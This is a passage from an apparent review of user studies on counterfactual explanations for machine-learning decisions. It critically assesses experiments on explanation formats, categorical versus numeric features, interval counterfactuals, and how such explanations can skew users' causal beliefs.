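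The game's design may be part of the reason. As the researchers describe a round, the program computes a counterfactual from the player's choices, shows it to the player for review and feeds it to the shub. If so, the score partly measures how often the program found a diet that worked, which the benchmark had already measured. DiCE players also changed plants 1 and 3 more often, perhaps because DiCE's varied suggestions included them. The game did not include a fourth planet without suggestions, which would have shown what players could do on their own.

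### Sixteen survey questions

The researchers compared the two explanation groups on 16 survey statements. The table shows average agreement with seven of them.

| Statement | UFCE | DiCE | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I did not understand the suggestions | 2.26 | 2.70 | .167 |
| I do not understand how the tool works | 2.59 | 3.14 | .076 |
| The suggestions seem incomplete | 3.42 | 2.96 | .118 |
| I learned from the suggestions how to choose a good diet | 3.85 | 3.39 | .038 |
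| I did not use the suggestions | 2.25 | 2.83 | .026 |
| I am confident in the suggestions | 3.95 | 3.57 | .040 |
| I do not feel safe relying on the suggestions | 2.14 | 2.87 | .009 |

Only the last four of the 16 statements have p below .05, and the researchers did not correct for the number of statements. If the 16 were independent and the groups did not really differ, at least one would still fall below .05 more than half the time. The strict Bonferroni correction divides .05 by 16, and none of the four meets the resulting threshold of about .003. UFCE may still have had an effect, because it came out ahead on 13 of the 16 statements, which fits a mild general preference. But we can't tell from the data which particular attitudes it affected.

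The survey analysis may also include some people whom the researchers had meant to remove. If people answered in whole numbers, 26 respondents cannot produce the DiCE group's unrounded average of 2.827 for not using the suggestions, but 29 can (82 ÷ 29). Several other DiCE averages fit 28 or 29 people.

In the abstract, Suffian and colleagues report that UFCE's explanations improved task performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust. The performance claim holds up, with the reservation about who was choosing the diets. UFCE improved comprehension only compared with giving people no explanation, and DiCE did that too. UFCE did not significantly outperform DiCE on the plant questions, understanding the suggestions or understanding the tool. The three groups trusted the tool's predictions about equally (p = .951). The researchers are more careful in their discussion, where they warn that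 success at picking out plants does not prove a full mental model. They also note that the study could miss medium-sized effects.

The game also cannot show whether setting limits helps people understand, because participants in both explanation groups set them. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) cite the game as evidence that counterfactuals with user feedback lead to better objective understanding than counterfactuals without it, but the game did not compare the two.

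Their own experiment addresses the question more directly. Sixty-four non-experts explored counterfactuals for a model's decisions. Some could set the importance of each feature and exclude features, some had these settings varied at random by the program, and some had fixed settings. Everyone could request new counterfactuals as often as they liked. Objective understanding did not differ between the groups. People with control reported the most mental demand and frustration, and people with fixed settings felt they understood best. Choosing weights is more abstract than saying how much debt one can repay, so UFCE's limits might be less of a burden. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that control over the search teaches people how the model works.

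### Whether a workable step is enough

A defender of UFCE could answer that a refused applicant wants the loan and doesn't need to understand the model. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) illustrates the distinction with Mario, a homeowner whose bank has refused him a loan for renovations. He might ask what led to the refusal or how he could improve his chances in future, and a good answer to the second question need not answer the first. On this view, UFCE succeeded in the game because its players got better results, and it doesn't matter whether they could name the plants.

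People's stated preferences are consistent with this. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* used ratings from about 200 people to test which qualities of an explanation predict overall satisfaction. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors, and understandability was among the weaker ones.

The defence still needs evidence that the step works for the person who takes it. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) divides the success of a recommendation into whether people follow it and whether following it improves their situation. The UFCE benchmark measured neither. Its rule of offering the nearest candidate is based on the idea that people prefer to do less. However, *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports experiments in which distance did not affect people's willingness to accept a recommendation.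 People were most likely to act when the distance was smallest, but beyond that point distance made no difference. Choudhury and colleagues' interviewees usually did choose the option that was closer by their own measure. Perhaps people use distance to choose between two plans but not to decide whether to accept one.

The evidence for the limits themselves is stronger. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), earlier research found that people benefited more from ruling out changes or setting ranges than from ranking features by priority. That favours asking users for limits, as UFCE does, over using weights like those in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment.

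A feasible step may not leave a person better off. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that existing methods usually aim only to change the model's prediction, regardless of whether the action benefits the person. For example, a loan applicant who moved a debt into a relative's name would get the lender's model to approve the loan, but the household would owe as much as before.

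The defence is weakest when circumstances change before the applicant has carried out the plan. Suppose the applicant accepts UFCE's plan of an income of 43.75 and a debt of 12.25, but the pay rise brings the income only to 43. Someone who knew the lender's rule would see that paying the debt down to 12 makes up for the shortfall, but someone with only the plan would just know that it had failed. They could run the program again if the lender lets applicants use it, but not if all they have is a letter of refusal.

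People who don't understand a model are also less able to notice bad advice. In *Show Me How* (2025), people got counterfactual advice through a conversational agent, and 28 of them (82.3%) completed the first of three recourse tasks, in two minutes on average, which is a success by the defender's standard. But about 65% of the users with some background knowledge checked the advice against the visual explanations, compared with about 29% of the novices. Novices also asked fewer follow-up questions, which the researchers interpreted as possible over-reliance. An applicant who follows advice blindly does as well as one who checks it if the advice is correct, but does worse if the program recommends a debt of 5 where 10 would have been enough.

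### Putting feasibility into words

UFCE presents its results as a table of altered values, so the reader has to work out how to act on each one. In *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations*, Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) worked on the wording of counterfactuals without changing how they are found. They first asked 33 undergraduates to turn counterfactuals for refused loans into advice for the applicant. Of the 108 pieces of advice, 39 gave only the target values, 23 were vague about how much to change and 20 left out some of the changes. Only 8 gave the applicant's current figures alongside the new ones.

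The researchers then sorted features by what a person can do about them. In six data sets on health, education and finance, they counted 131 features:

| Kind of feature | Number | Wording in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Directly changeable | 9 | An instruction to raise or lower it |
| Changeable only through something else | 72 | Advice to take steps towards raising or lowering it |
| Unchangeable and not sensitive | 38 | A statement that another value would have improved the chances |
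| Unchangeable and sensitive, such as race | 12 | A statement that it contributed to the outcome |

Discretionary income belongs in the second row because people can change it only by earning more or spending less. By this count, people can directly change fewer than one in fourteen features, so a list of altered values will seldom work as instructions. The wording in the last row still shows a possible ground for complaint without telling anyone to change the feature.

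They tested the wording in three fields on 60 people, 54 of whom passed the attention check. Half saw the new wording, and half saw a basic version that treated every feature as changeable, so a student could be told to change their parents' level of education. People rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for feasibility, acceptability, articulation and sensitivity. The new wording scored significantly higher for feasibility in all three fields and for acceptability in health and education. It also scored higher for articulation and sensitivity, but not significantly. The abstract describes the results more favorably, reporting significant improvements on all four qualities in most of the fields.

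These results are tentative because only about nine people saw each version in each field. The basic version was also a weak baseline, since part of the gain in feasibility must come from removing its absurd advice. Readers of the better wording still wanted to know how to make the changes. "Take steps to increase your income" implies that income is hard to change but doesn't name any steps.

Salimi and colleagues collected only ratings and comments, so they did not find out whether anyone understood the decisions better. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested this with 252 people and invented loan decisions. Some people saw counterfactuals as numbers, some as sentences and some as pictures, and everyone answered twelve questions about what they had understood. The format affected how long people took but made no significant difference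 to how well they understood, so putting the same numbers into a sentence apparently does not help. Unlike Salimi and colleagues' sentences, these did not sort features by what an applicant can change, and that extra information may still help.

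## Categories versus numbers: the drink-driving study

VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same numbers in three formats and found no effect on understanding. The kind of feature an explanation mentions may matter more. "If you had eaten" refers to a category with two possible values, while "if you had weighed 80 kg instead of 75 kg" refers to a number with many possible values. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether people learn equally well about both kinds of feature, and whether they learn more from counterfactuals than from plain statements of cause.

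### An app that predicts who is over the limit

The researchers invented an app called SafeLimit that predicts whether someone's blood alcohol is over a legal driving limit of 0.08%. It applies a standard approximation, the Widmark equation, to five features. Units of alcohol drunk, body weight and the length of the drinking period are continuous, meaning they can take many values along a scale. Gender and whether the stomach is full or empty are categorical.

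The 127 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. In the training phase, they saw the details of 40 invented drinkers, one at a time, and judged whether the app would put each one over or under the limit. After each judgment, they saw the app's decision with a short text. One drinker, Sarah, was a 64 kg woman who had 4 units over 90 minutes on a full stomach. The counterfactual group (41 people) read that Sarah would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. The causal group (43) read that she was over because she drank 4 units, and the control group (43) read only that she was over.

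In the test phase, participants judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations, a task known as forward simulation. For each one, a prompt asked them to consider one feature, such as weight. Each phase had eight cases for each of the five features. Because all three groups had learned the app's decisions during training, any difference between them must come from the explanations. At the end, participants rated eight statements about their satisfaction and eight about their trust.

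### Two possibilities at once

Warren and colleagues expected counterfactuals to work best because of a theory developed by one of them, Ruth Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin. She and Lenart Celar set it out in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. According to the theory, someone who hears "she was over the limit because she drank 4 units" at first pictures only what happened. Someone who hears the counterfactual pictures both what happened and the alternative from the start, and can compare them. Eye-tracking experiments fit this account. People who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both situations, while people who hear a causal statement look only at the picture of the facts.

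Holding two situations in mind gives people more to reason with, but it also takes more effort. Delaney and colleagues describe experiments in which people were slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a changed input than when they predicted an output.

The table shows the average results for the drink-driving study.

| Measure | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
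| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group (p = .003), but the gain was small, at fewer than four extra correct answers in 80 cases. Always answering "over" would get half the cases right. The causal group did not differ significantly from either other group. A test for an ordered trend supported the ranking of counterfactual, causal, control, but such a test can give a positive result when only the counterfactual and control groups differ. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a gap of two percentage points, so it leaves open whether people learn slightly more from counterfactuals than from causal statements.

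If they do, the reason may have little to do with imagining two situations. Unlike the causal statement, the counterfactual about Sarah includes the fact that 3 units would have put her under the limit. During training, the counterfactual group received 40 such extra facts about where the limit lay.

### Preferred, but hardly more instructive

The counterfactual and causal groups differed much more clearly in their ratings than in their predictions. The counterfactual group was more satisfied (p = .002) and trusted the app more (p < .001). The researchers worry about such gaps between self-reported and objective results, because an explanation that pleases people without teaching them anything could lead them to trust a system they don't understand. People are poor judges of their own understanding. Byrne (2023), in *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes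 how people think they understand a device very well until they have to explain how it works.

The worry applies only partly here. The counterfactual group's ratings were not significantly higher than those of the control group, which read no reasons. Much of the split comes from the low ratings for causal statements, perhaps because "she drank 4 units" only repeats a number already on the screen. An experiment with a simulated insulin app, which Warren and colleagues cite, supports the worry more clearly. People who read rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative felt that they understood it better, but they predicted it no better than people who read no explanations. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

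Celar and Byrne repeated the comparison between counterfactual and causal explanations in four experiments with 731 participants in all. They used the drink-driving app and an unfamiliar one that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful but did not predict the app's decisions any better with them. In the second, people made their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Celar reports in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* that this advantage appeared only with an app that made correct decisions.

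People also did better on alcohol than on chemicals when the app was right, and worse when it was wrong. They were probably relying on what they already knew about drinking. Some of the correct answers in the 2022 study may also have come from prior knowledge.

### Why gender was easier than weight

The type of feature made a larger difference than the type of explanation. In the test phase, people were more accurate on gender cases than on any others, and more accurate on stomach cases than on weight or duration cases. Between training and test, accuracy rose for gender and stomach (both p < .001) but did not change significantly for units, weight or duration. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of gender and stomach, which each had two possible values in the materials, while weight had 36 and duration had 60. They suggest people might be able to keep track of about four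 values, because accuracy was also higher for units than for weight and duration.

Byrne's theory suggests why a counterfactual about a category might be easier to use than one about a number. Someone who learns that a drinker would have been under the limit on a full stomach pictures the only two possible situations, an empty stomach and a full one. Someone who learns that a 75 kg drinker would have been under the limit at 80 kg also pictures two situations, but doesn't know what would happen at 77 kg. Older research is consistent with this, finding that when people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they seldom change a continuous quantity such as speed or time.

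However, the experiment doesn't show that categories improve explanations. The control group, which saw no explanations, had the same advantage on gender and stomach cases, and the effect of explanations did not vary detectably between features (p = .335). The data support the claim that people learn about a feature with two values faster than about one with many. Warren and colleagues go further in their abstract, concluding that users more readily understand *explanations* that refer to categories.

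The choice of cases also favored categories. The researchers chose each case so that changing one feature would reverse the decision. For the same drinks and weight, the app estimates more alcohol in a woman's blood than in a man's, so changing gender alone can reverse the decision only if the woman is over the limit and the man is under it. Every woman in the gender cases must therefore have been over the limit, and every man under it. Similarly, everyone with an empty stomach in the stomach cases must have been over the limit, and everyone with a full stomach under it. A participant could get all of these cases right by looking at that one feature, but this wouldn't work for weight, because the weight at which someone passes the limit depends on the other four features.

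Such a rule can also be dangerous. Someone who concluded that a full stomach keeps drinkers under the limit would have got every stomach case right, but would be badly wrong about a person who drank ten units with dinner.

### What the search programs leave out

Programs that search for counterfactuals usually treat categorical and numeric features alike. Many convert each categorical feature into columns of 0s and 1s (one-hot encoding), then measure distance over all the columns. Counting changed features doesn't separate them either, since eating first and weighing 5 kg more each count as one change. Warren and colleagues knew of no method, among more than 100, that prioritized categorical features when explaining a decision.

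Checking that an explanation is actionable doesn't ensure that people understand it. Drinkers control how much they drink and for how long, but participants did not improve on those cases. They did best on gender, which a program that enforces actionability would rule out. An example in Warren, Smyth and Keane's *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, a follow-up from the same year, shows how much actionable explanations can differ from understandable ones. A woman is over the limit, and three altered cases would each put her under it. The labels are the researchers' own.

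| Case | Gender | Stomach | Units drunk | Weight | Drinking period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drinker | Woman | Empty | 5 | 90 kg | 1 hour |
| "Bad" | Man | Full | 4 | 90 kg | 3 hours |
| "Good" | Woman | Empty | 5 | 100 kg | 1.5 hours |
| "Better" | Man | Full | 5 | 90 kg | 1 hour |

The "bad" case changes four features, while the "good" and "better" cases change two each. Both changes in the "better" case are categorical. But the woman could not follow any of them as advice for the evening, because she would have to weigh 10 kg more in the "good" case and be a man in the other two. She would still learn something about how the app works from the "better" case, and this might give her grounds to question the app.

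### Turning numbers into "higher" and "lower"

A program can favor counterfactuals that change a category only if they exist, so the researchers counted them in seven public data sets in the follow-up study. They looked for pairs of similar cases with different outcomes and checked whether at least one of the differences was categorical. Pairs with a categorical difference were rare. In the blood-alcohol data, only 0.4% of cases had a pair that differed in one category and nothing else. A set of 690 credit applications had no pairs with a categorical difference, even when the researchers allowed up to five differences.

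The researchers therefore developed two methods that find a counterfactual in the usual way and then replace its numbers with labels. The global method splits each feature at its median. The median weight in their data was 94 kg, so anyone heavier counts as "high". This method fails when the original and altered values fall on the same side of the median, as with 100 kg and 115 kg, because both get the same label. It could explain about 39% of cases when every changed feature had to get a different label, and about 80% when only one did. The local method avoids this problem by describing the altered value only as "higher" or "lower" than the original.

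They scored both methods on distance, where lower is better. The local method averaged 0.99 and the global method 1.05, compared with 0.93 for a version that kept the numbers and chose the closest case. The researchers expected easier comprehension to make up for the slightly greater distance, but they did not test this on readers in this paper.

In the loan example, "With a lower debt, you would have been approved" doesn't suggest a fixed limit of 10, so it avoids the misreading that the original sentence invites. But an applicant who follows this advice by paying the debt down from 15 to 12 scores −6 and gets another refusal. The global method has the same problem. If the median debt were 12, a debt of 12 would count as "low" and the lender would still refuse. Warren, Smyth and Keane accept that some users need exact values and propose adding the original numbers on request. They see the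 labels as most useful to people who want a general idea of how a system decides, such as someone checking whether it is fair. Explanations could also give a range of acceptable values.

### Later experiments

Another 2022 study, *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* by Xinyue Dai and colleagues, examined the wording of explanations and the question people have to answer. It compared counterfactuals with "prefactuals", which describe how an outcome could be different in the future. For a loan, a counterfactual would be "if your debt had been 10, you would have been approved", and a prefactual would be "if you cut your debt to 10, you will be approved". The 243 participants used a simulated app that predicted grass growth on dairy farms, or an equivalent app about an alien planet.

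The two wordings helped equally, but equal scores can't show how much either one helped. People were more accurate at diagnosis (working back from an outcome to its cause) than at prediction (working forward from causes to an outcome), so an experimenter who tests only one of these tasks could overestimate or underestimate how well people understand an explanation.

Since then, Warren has run two more experiments, with 136 and 211 people. Her doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), draws the same conclusions from them as from the first: counterfactuals improve understanding and are slightly better than causal explanations, people prefer them, and categories are easier to understand than numbers. Some newer work has looked only at preference. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a 17-person study of explanations for smart homes, both research questions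 are about which kind of explanation people prefer.

Dai (2025), in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, found that counterfactuals can also change people's choices. Five of her experiments used risky-choice problems, in which most people pick a sure option or a gamble depending on whether the wording stresses gains or losses. An AI system recommended the option that fewer people usually pick. People seldom switched to it when the AI gave only a recommendation, but they did switch when it added a counterfactual explanation. Dai takes this as evidence that counterfactuals make people consider alternatives. However, the two options in such problems usually have the same average payoff, so switching doesn't show better judgment. The same effect could also help a system persuade people to follow bad advice.

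## Ranges versus single values: the house-price study

A range tells applicants how much a feature needs to change, which "higher" and "lower" do not. An interval counterfactual gives each numerical feature a lower and an upper value, and every combination of values within those bounds produces the desired output. A point counterfactual guarantees that output for only one exact case. In the loan example, the point counterfactual is a debt of 10 at an income of 40. An interval counterfactual could guarantee approval for any income from 38 to 42 combined with any debt from 4.6 to 8.6, so an applicant who took a job paying 38 would still be approved if their debt was in that range.

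### How a program finds a safe range

The nearest case that a model accepts usually lies close to the model's boundary, so a small slip can undo the result. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, changed the search to allow for slips:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x' + s) \ge \tau \;\text{ for every } s \text{ with } \|s\|_\infty \le \rho$$

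Here $h$ is the model's score, $\tau$ is the score needed for the desired outcome, and $s$ is any deviation from the suggested case $x'$. The condition on $s$ means that no feature may deviate by more than $\rho$. These deviations form a box centered on $x'$, and within this box a person can choose a value for each feature independently of the others.

A box contains infinitely many cases, so instead of checking them one by one, the program alternates between two searches. The first finds the nearest acceptable case. The second looks inside the box around that case for the point that falls furthest short of the required score. If there is one, the program adds its deviation from the case to a list, and the first search then finds the nearest case that would still reach the required score under every deviation on the list. The program stops when no point in the box falls short.

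To stay safe, a wider box has to sit further inside the accepted region, so its center is further from the person's own case. A box also leaves out many cases that the model would accept, because its straight sides can't follow a sloping boundary. The method gives ranges only for numerical features and holds categorical ones fixed, although participants in the drink-driving study did best on categorical ones.

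### Seventy houses

Tabea Röber, one of Maragno's co-authors, later tested these intervals on people. Röber and colleagues (2026) recruited 236 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate house prices with an AI's help, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first, a control group, got no explanation. The second saw feature importance scores, a form of feature attribution that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The third saw point counterfactuals, and the fourth saw interval counterfactuals.

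The AI was a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on a synthetic set of 2,000 houses based on the Dutch market. It accounted for 77% of the variation in price among houses outside the training set, but participants did not know this.

Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the AI to price it 50,000 lower. The point and interval versions had the same limits. Neither could change the postcode, the energy rating or the status of a historic building, or propose a house with no bathroom, less than 30 square meters of living space or a construction year after 2024. Each interval covered 10% of a feature's full range. If living areas ran from 50 to 250 square meters, the interval would be 20 square meters wide.

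Everyone went through the same three blocks, 70 houses in all.

| Block | What people saw | What they did | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | The house, the AI's price and the explanation | Estimated the true price | Only the interval group was more accurate |
| 2 (20 houses) | The house alone | Estimated the true price and the AI's price | No group was better at estimating the AI's price |
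| 3 (30 houses) | The house, with 30% of its features hidden in half the trials | Chose whether the AI or they themselves would estimate the price | The interval group chose the AI more often, but not when features were hidden |

In the second block, participants saw the true price, the AI's price and the explanation after each estimate, so they had 20 chances to learn how the AI worked. In the third block, they got no feedback on prices. They started with a score of 100 and lost points on each trial in proportion to how far their estimate was from the true price. A higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

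### What the interval group gained

The interval group had a small advantage in the first block. With errors standardized, its coefficient was about −0.16 (p < .05), an improvement of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with the control group on three measures of accuracy, and one result below .05 among nine comparisons is weak evidence.

It is also doubtful that the first block measured understanding of the model. The researchers showed participants the AI's price and scored their estimates against the true price. Since the AI was fairly accurate, someone could do well by staying close to its price. The first block's results therefore can't show whether the intervals taught people something about houses or just made the AI's price look more convincing.

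In the second block, which came closer to forward simulation, none of the explanations helped people predict the AI's price for a new house. This is the study's most direct test of understanding, and it does not support the abstract's claim that intervals improve model understanding.

In the same abstract, Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types. But the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. The interval group did significantly better than the control group, while the point group did not. That can happen even when the interval and point groups score almost the same, if one group's difference from the control group just reaches significance and the other's just misses it. In their conclusion, the researchers are more careful and claim improvements only over the control group.

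The abstract also describes the design as "within-subjects", meaning that each person tries every condition, but each person saw only one kind of explanation. The study therefore compared groups of about 59 people instead of comparing people with themselves, as researchers can in a within-subjects design. People also differed in their skill at pricing houses, and adjusting for education, age and experience removes only some of that noise.

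The point counterfactuals were valid, and the program kept them within sensible limits, but they produced no detectable gain over showing people the AI's price alone. In the drink-driving study, counterfactuals had given a small gain. With ten features involved, people may not have learned much from a single altered house. The researchers call the task relatively complex and acknowledge that online participants, whom they paid £1.50 for a survey and 70 trials, may lack the motivation for it.

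### Choosing the AI is not the same as understanding it

Taken literally, the third-block coefficient of 3.989 (p < .01) would raise a person's chance of choosing the AI from 50% to about 98%. Coefficients in this kind of model can become very large when many people choose the same way in almost every trial, so this one is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. When features were hidden, the interval group had no advantage, perhaps because everyone had more reason to leave the decision to the AI with less information about the house.

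Röber and colleagues call this choice demonstrated trust, a term from Miller's (2022) *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* Miller objected that most studies ask people to rate their trust on a scale, which measures what they feel and not what they do. Miller also objected that researchers usually count more trust as a good result without knowing whether the trust is warranted, even though a good explanation of a poor model should lower people's trust.

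The third block addresses the first objection, because people had to hand over a decision that affected their chance of a prize, but it doesn't address the second. A participant who clicked on the AI thirty times without looking at any of the houses would count as the most trusting in the study. Röber and colleagues say they would have had to vary the model's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

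In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe what that participant is doing as "merely complying with the system". People who follow all of an accurate system's advice can perform well, but their reliance is appropriate only when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured this objectively. Their count of how interventions such as explanations affected appropriate reliance is discouraging, with seven studies reporting a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect.

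Reliance and understanding are only loosely related. Someone who understood the house-price model well might rely on it less because they had noticed that it misjudges a certain type of house. Röber and colleagues suggest that understanding fosters trust, and they use this to interpret the result that women relied on the AI more often than men. But the interval group relied on the AI more without being any better at predicting it.

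### Ranges for refused loans

VanNostrand and colleagues compared ranges with points directly and found much larger benefits for ranges. All 252 participants read about refused loan applications with four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan size and the loan length. Half of them saw point counterfactuals and half saw "regions", the study's name for interval counterfactuals. The regions were generated for a random forest by FACET, a program that guarantees approval for every case inside a region. The researchers crossed the two types with the three presentation formats, making six groups.

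The twelve questions covered three skills, with four questions on each. In the first set, people chose which of two changes was more likely to get the application approved, or said that neither would help. In the second, they predicted the decision for a new application. In the third, they looked at an approved application and picked the feature most likely to lead to a refusal if it changed a little.

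| Measure | Regions | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Self-reported understanding (of 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Predictions marked "very likely" (of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 |

All three differences were highly significant, even after a strict correction for the eight hypotheses the researchers registered internally in advance. The region group did better on each of the three skills and took no longer to answer, although its explanations contained more numbers. They were also more satisfied and trusted the algorithm somewhat more. Unlike in some other studies, people judged their own understanding fairly accurately, and those who felt they understood more tended to answer more questions correctly.

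The score for points is low. Random guessing would get about 4.3 questions right (a third of the first set, half of the second and a quarter of the third), so people who were told exactly how to get the loan answered only about one more question correctly.

The participants' own accounts suggest why. Of the 125 people with point counterfactuals, 45 described judging whether an application was close enough to the suggested one. Closeness is a poor guide because a nearby application can be rejected while a distant one is approved. In the region group, 59 of 127 people instead described checking whether each value fell inside its range, and 42 talked about how much room was left before the end of the range, which one of them called "wiggle room".

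Some suggestions seemed senseless to participants even when the range was clear. Some of the suggested changes had applicants earning less or borrowing more, and the researchers deliberately included some of these cases. Although participants were told to ignore their own expectations about the changes, 69 of the 252 expressed confusion about why the algorithm required those values, and one suspected a predatory lender that preferred poorer customers with bigger loans. These participants understood which changes were needed, which was all the task required. A real applicant, without such instructions, might well dismiss the advice as a mistake.

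### Why ranges did so much better on loans

The two studies may disagree because they asked people for different things. VanNostrand and colleagues kept the explanation on the screen during every question and built the questions from it. For the third set, they took an application that matched the explanation and moved one value close to the end of its approved range. People shown the region could find the answer by seeing which value was nearest to a limit, but people shown the point had no limits to look at. The region group's high score shows that people can read ranges and apply them correctly, which someone who wants a loan needs to do.

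Röber and colleagues' second block was harder because people had to judge a new house without an explanation, using only what they remembered from earlier houses. An interval around one house gives little information about another with a different garden and postcode. So ranges probably help people use an explanation for the case it describes, without giving them a mental model that carries over to other cases. This fits both sets of results, but the studies also differed in the number of features, the kind of prediction and the pay, and nobody has yet given the same people both tests.

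Ranges also contain more information than points, as VanNostrand and colleagues point out. They expected ranges to work better partly because Bove and colleagues had found that several point counterfactuals improved understanding more than one did. Kölmel and colleagues object that when interactive and static explanations are compared, the version that seems better often just contains more information. The same objection applies here, so the loan study can't show whether a range works better than, say, three well-chosen points. This hardly matters to a lender deciding what to put in a letter, since a range is a compact way to include the extra information. It matters more for claims about how people think, because the benefit might come from the extra information rather than the range format.

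More information doesn't always help, though. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people on Prolific to estimate house prices or salaries using one to four similar examples with known values. Errors were lower with two examples than with one, but higher with four than with three.

Their experiment also found a clear advantage for one type of explanation. One group saw only the examples, and two others also got straight-line calculations for adjusting the known values. The last group got a chain of counterfactuals that turned each example into the house in question step by step, with the AI's estimate at each step, such as the price with a larger living area and then the price with a lower building quality as well. This group made smaller errors than the other three (p < .0001) and gave narrower price ranges (p = .0008), while the other three did not differ significantly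 from one another.

Those gains are again in accuracy about the true price. Each chain ends at the house in question, so its last step closely approximates the AI's own estimate, and people could do well by averaging the last steps. In an earlier, smaller study of the same tool, participants typically left the intermediate-step columns closed. One participant, convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases, said they then felt lazy about looking at the details.

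## What readers conclude that the explanation does not say

A reader can use an explanation correctly for the case it describes and still form a false belief about the model, like the loan applicant who infers a fixed debt limit from one counterfactual. Readers can also form false beliefs about the world, because a sentence about what would have changed a prediction sounds much like one about what would have changed the outcome.

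### Advice for Tom

People use counterfactuals to work out everyday causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, give the example of a runner with a sprained ankle who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses the race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another one without that side effect, because they compare what happened with what would have happened if the runner had taken the other one. Most machine-learning models, however, learn only correlations. If people who rent penthouses tend to earn more, a model can use the penthouse to predict a high salary, even though renting one doesn't raise their salary.

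To find out whether readers miss this difference, Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people on Prolific to advise a friend called Tom, who wants a higher salary. They randomly assigned 30 people to a control group that heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used nine features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. The other 32 also read a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Some of the nine features plausibly affect pay (a degree, working in the private or public sector), some look irrelevant (the plant, a smart watch), and some are more likely to result from high pay (expensive clothes, a penthouse).

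For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary. The counterfactual group recommended the changes more strongly than either other group did (both p < .001), but their expectations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = .36). The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed people's views about what would help Tom without changing their views about which features go with high pay. Tešić and Hahn conclude that counterfactuals can skew causal beliefs.

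The effect was small (η² = 0.03, so a person's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings). It did not appear for the degree or the sector, probably because people recommended those anyway. It came from the other seven features, most of which would not raise Tom's salary. A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect.

Recommending a change isn't quite the same as believing it causes the outcome. An office plant is cheap, so someone might think it worth a try without believing it would work. Tešić and Hahn also invented the AI system and its explanations, and in their scenario any one of the nine changes would have flipped the prediction, which is unlikely in a real model. But people know a lot about salaries, and Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in fields where readers know less and can't tell that a suggestion is silly.

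Experts make the same mistake. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), published business research often presents the relationship between a feature and a model's prediction as the relationship between that feature and the actual outcome.

### A better prediction and the same salary

Suppose Tom takes the advice and rents a penthouse. The system now predicts that he earns at least £30,000. The counterfactual was correct, he could act on it, and other people in the data rent penthouses, so it could have passed every feasibility check. But his salary is the same, and he has less of it left after rent. Like the loan applicant who moves a debt into a relative's name, he has improved the prediction without improving his finances.

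König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, add that such advice may stop working when the provider refits the model. If many low earners rented penthouses, the new data would no longer link penthouses to high pay, and the next version of the system would ignore them. Anyone still paying for one would no longer get a better prediction from it. Their *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes between acceptance, where the prediction changes, and improvement, where the real situation changes. The method recommends only actions that lead to improvement, which requires knowing which features cause which. A lender usually can't work that out from its records of past customers.

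The causal reading is correct for the model, since renting the penthouse would change its prediction. The reader's only mistake is to assume that it would also change the outcome in the real world, and the wording of an ordinary counterfactual doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Questions with no answer in the explanation

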